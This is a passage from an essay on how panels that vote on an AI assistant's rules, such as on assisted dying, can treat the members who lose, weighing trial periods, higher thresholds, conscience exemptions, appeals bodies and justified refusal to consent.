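| Outside appeals body | Independent reviewers can suspend a rule | Argument, with mixed indirect evidence |

People have less to fear from taking part in a vote if they know that no majority can take away certain rights. But someone has to choose which rights to protect, and the two sides of the assisted-dying debate could disagree, with one arguing for the right to life and the other for the right to information. The side that loses that argument may be angrier than if it had lost a vote, because it never got to vote on the question. The safeguard works best for limits that both sides already support.

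A higher threshold can apply in one direction only. The panel might need a two-thirds majority to permit more detail about dangerous viruses but only a simple majority to permit less. This suits cases where nearly everyone agrees that one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, which isn't true of assisted dying. The Brexit petitioners' demand for 60% shows that losers may want a higher threshold, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted defeat under one.

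Trial periods have the most encouraging precedent. Stockholm ran a congestion charge as a trial for about seven months in 2006, then held a referendum. In surveys before the trial, most residents opposed the charge, but a majority of the city's voters chose to keep it. This is evidence that experience can change people's minds about a policy, but it doesn't show that those who still opposed the charge accepted the result. Drivers could also see whether traffic had improved. A trial of the assisted-dying rule could similarly show how often the assistant misses signs of despair, but it can't resolve the objection that the conversation is wrong in itself. If a rule's failure could be catastrophic, a live trial would create the risk that the losers wanted to avoid, so any testing has to happen before release.

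A conscience exemption protects people from complicity. For example, a contractor could decline to write training conversations about assisted dying, and a hospice could offer the assistant with that subject turned off. Like a user setting, an exemption doesn't help losers who fear the decision will harm other people. It also can't extend to every rule. A developer who conscientiously objects to human control of AI shouldn't get a version that ignores orders to stop.

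An outside appeals body is worth having because it can catch and correct errors, such as a company breaking its own voting rules or hiding test results from the panel, even if the people who lose their appeals are no happier. It would also create new losers. The results from Robinson and Evans suggest that people would judge its rulings largely by whether they agreed with them, though the Finnish experiment found a slight advantage for experts. In Britain, opponents of Brexit won a Supreme Court case in January 2017 that required Parliament to approve the start of the process. Parliament then approved it, so the opponents got a proper procedure but not the outcome they wanted.

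### Losers who should not consent

Suppose the panel voted, after a weekend run with scrupulous fairness, to let the assistant help landlords screen out disabled tenants. The disabled members who lost should not accept that rule, and an organizer who persuaded them to accept it would have harmed them. Low acceptance among losers can be a sign that the decision is wrong.

Thacher raises the same concern about policing in *The limits of procedural justice*, arguing that tactics for winning compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work, because otherwise nobody can tell manipulation from proper deference. Robinson and Evans cite the argument that many Black Americans distrust the police for historical and structural reasons that courteous treatment can't address. They add that their own results are somewhat reassuring, since fair-sounding language doesn't seem to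 add much legitimacy to a ruling that readers find unjust.

A majority can have the right to decide even if the minority has no duty to go along. An essay on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians makes this distinction for governments, which may be morally permitted to make and enforce a law that no citizen has a duty to obey. On this view, the company may be entitled to apply the panel's rule even though the 38 are still entitled to withhold their support. Refusing support doesn't justify threatening the company's staff or the other panelists.

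The organizer is badly placed to judge whether the refusers are mistaken, though it will often think they are. Their objection deserves particular weight if the harm would be irreversible, if it would fall on people who had no vote, or if the company kept relevant facts from the panel. In those cases, an outsider should examine the objection, even if only one member raises it.

Whether or not the losers' refusal to accept the decision is justified, the organizers should tell them truthfully how much influence they had. They should also publish the losers' dissent in their own words, say what evidence would reopen the question, and invite them back on the same terms as everyone else. The company should report the refusal as one of the results of the process, and should not keep messaging the losers to raise their acceptance score. If panelists must sign a confidentiality agreement, it should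 allow them to take evidence of serious danger to a regulator.
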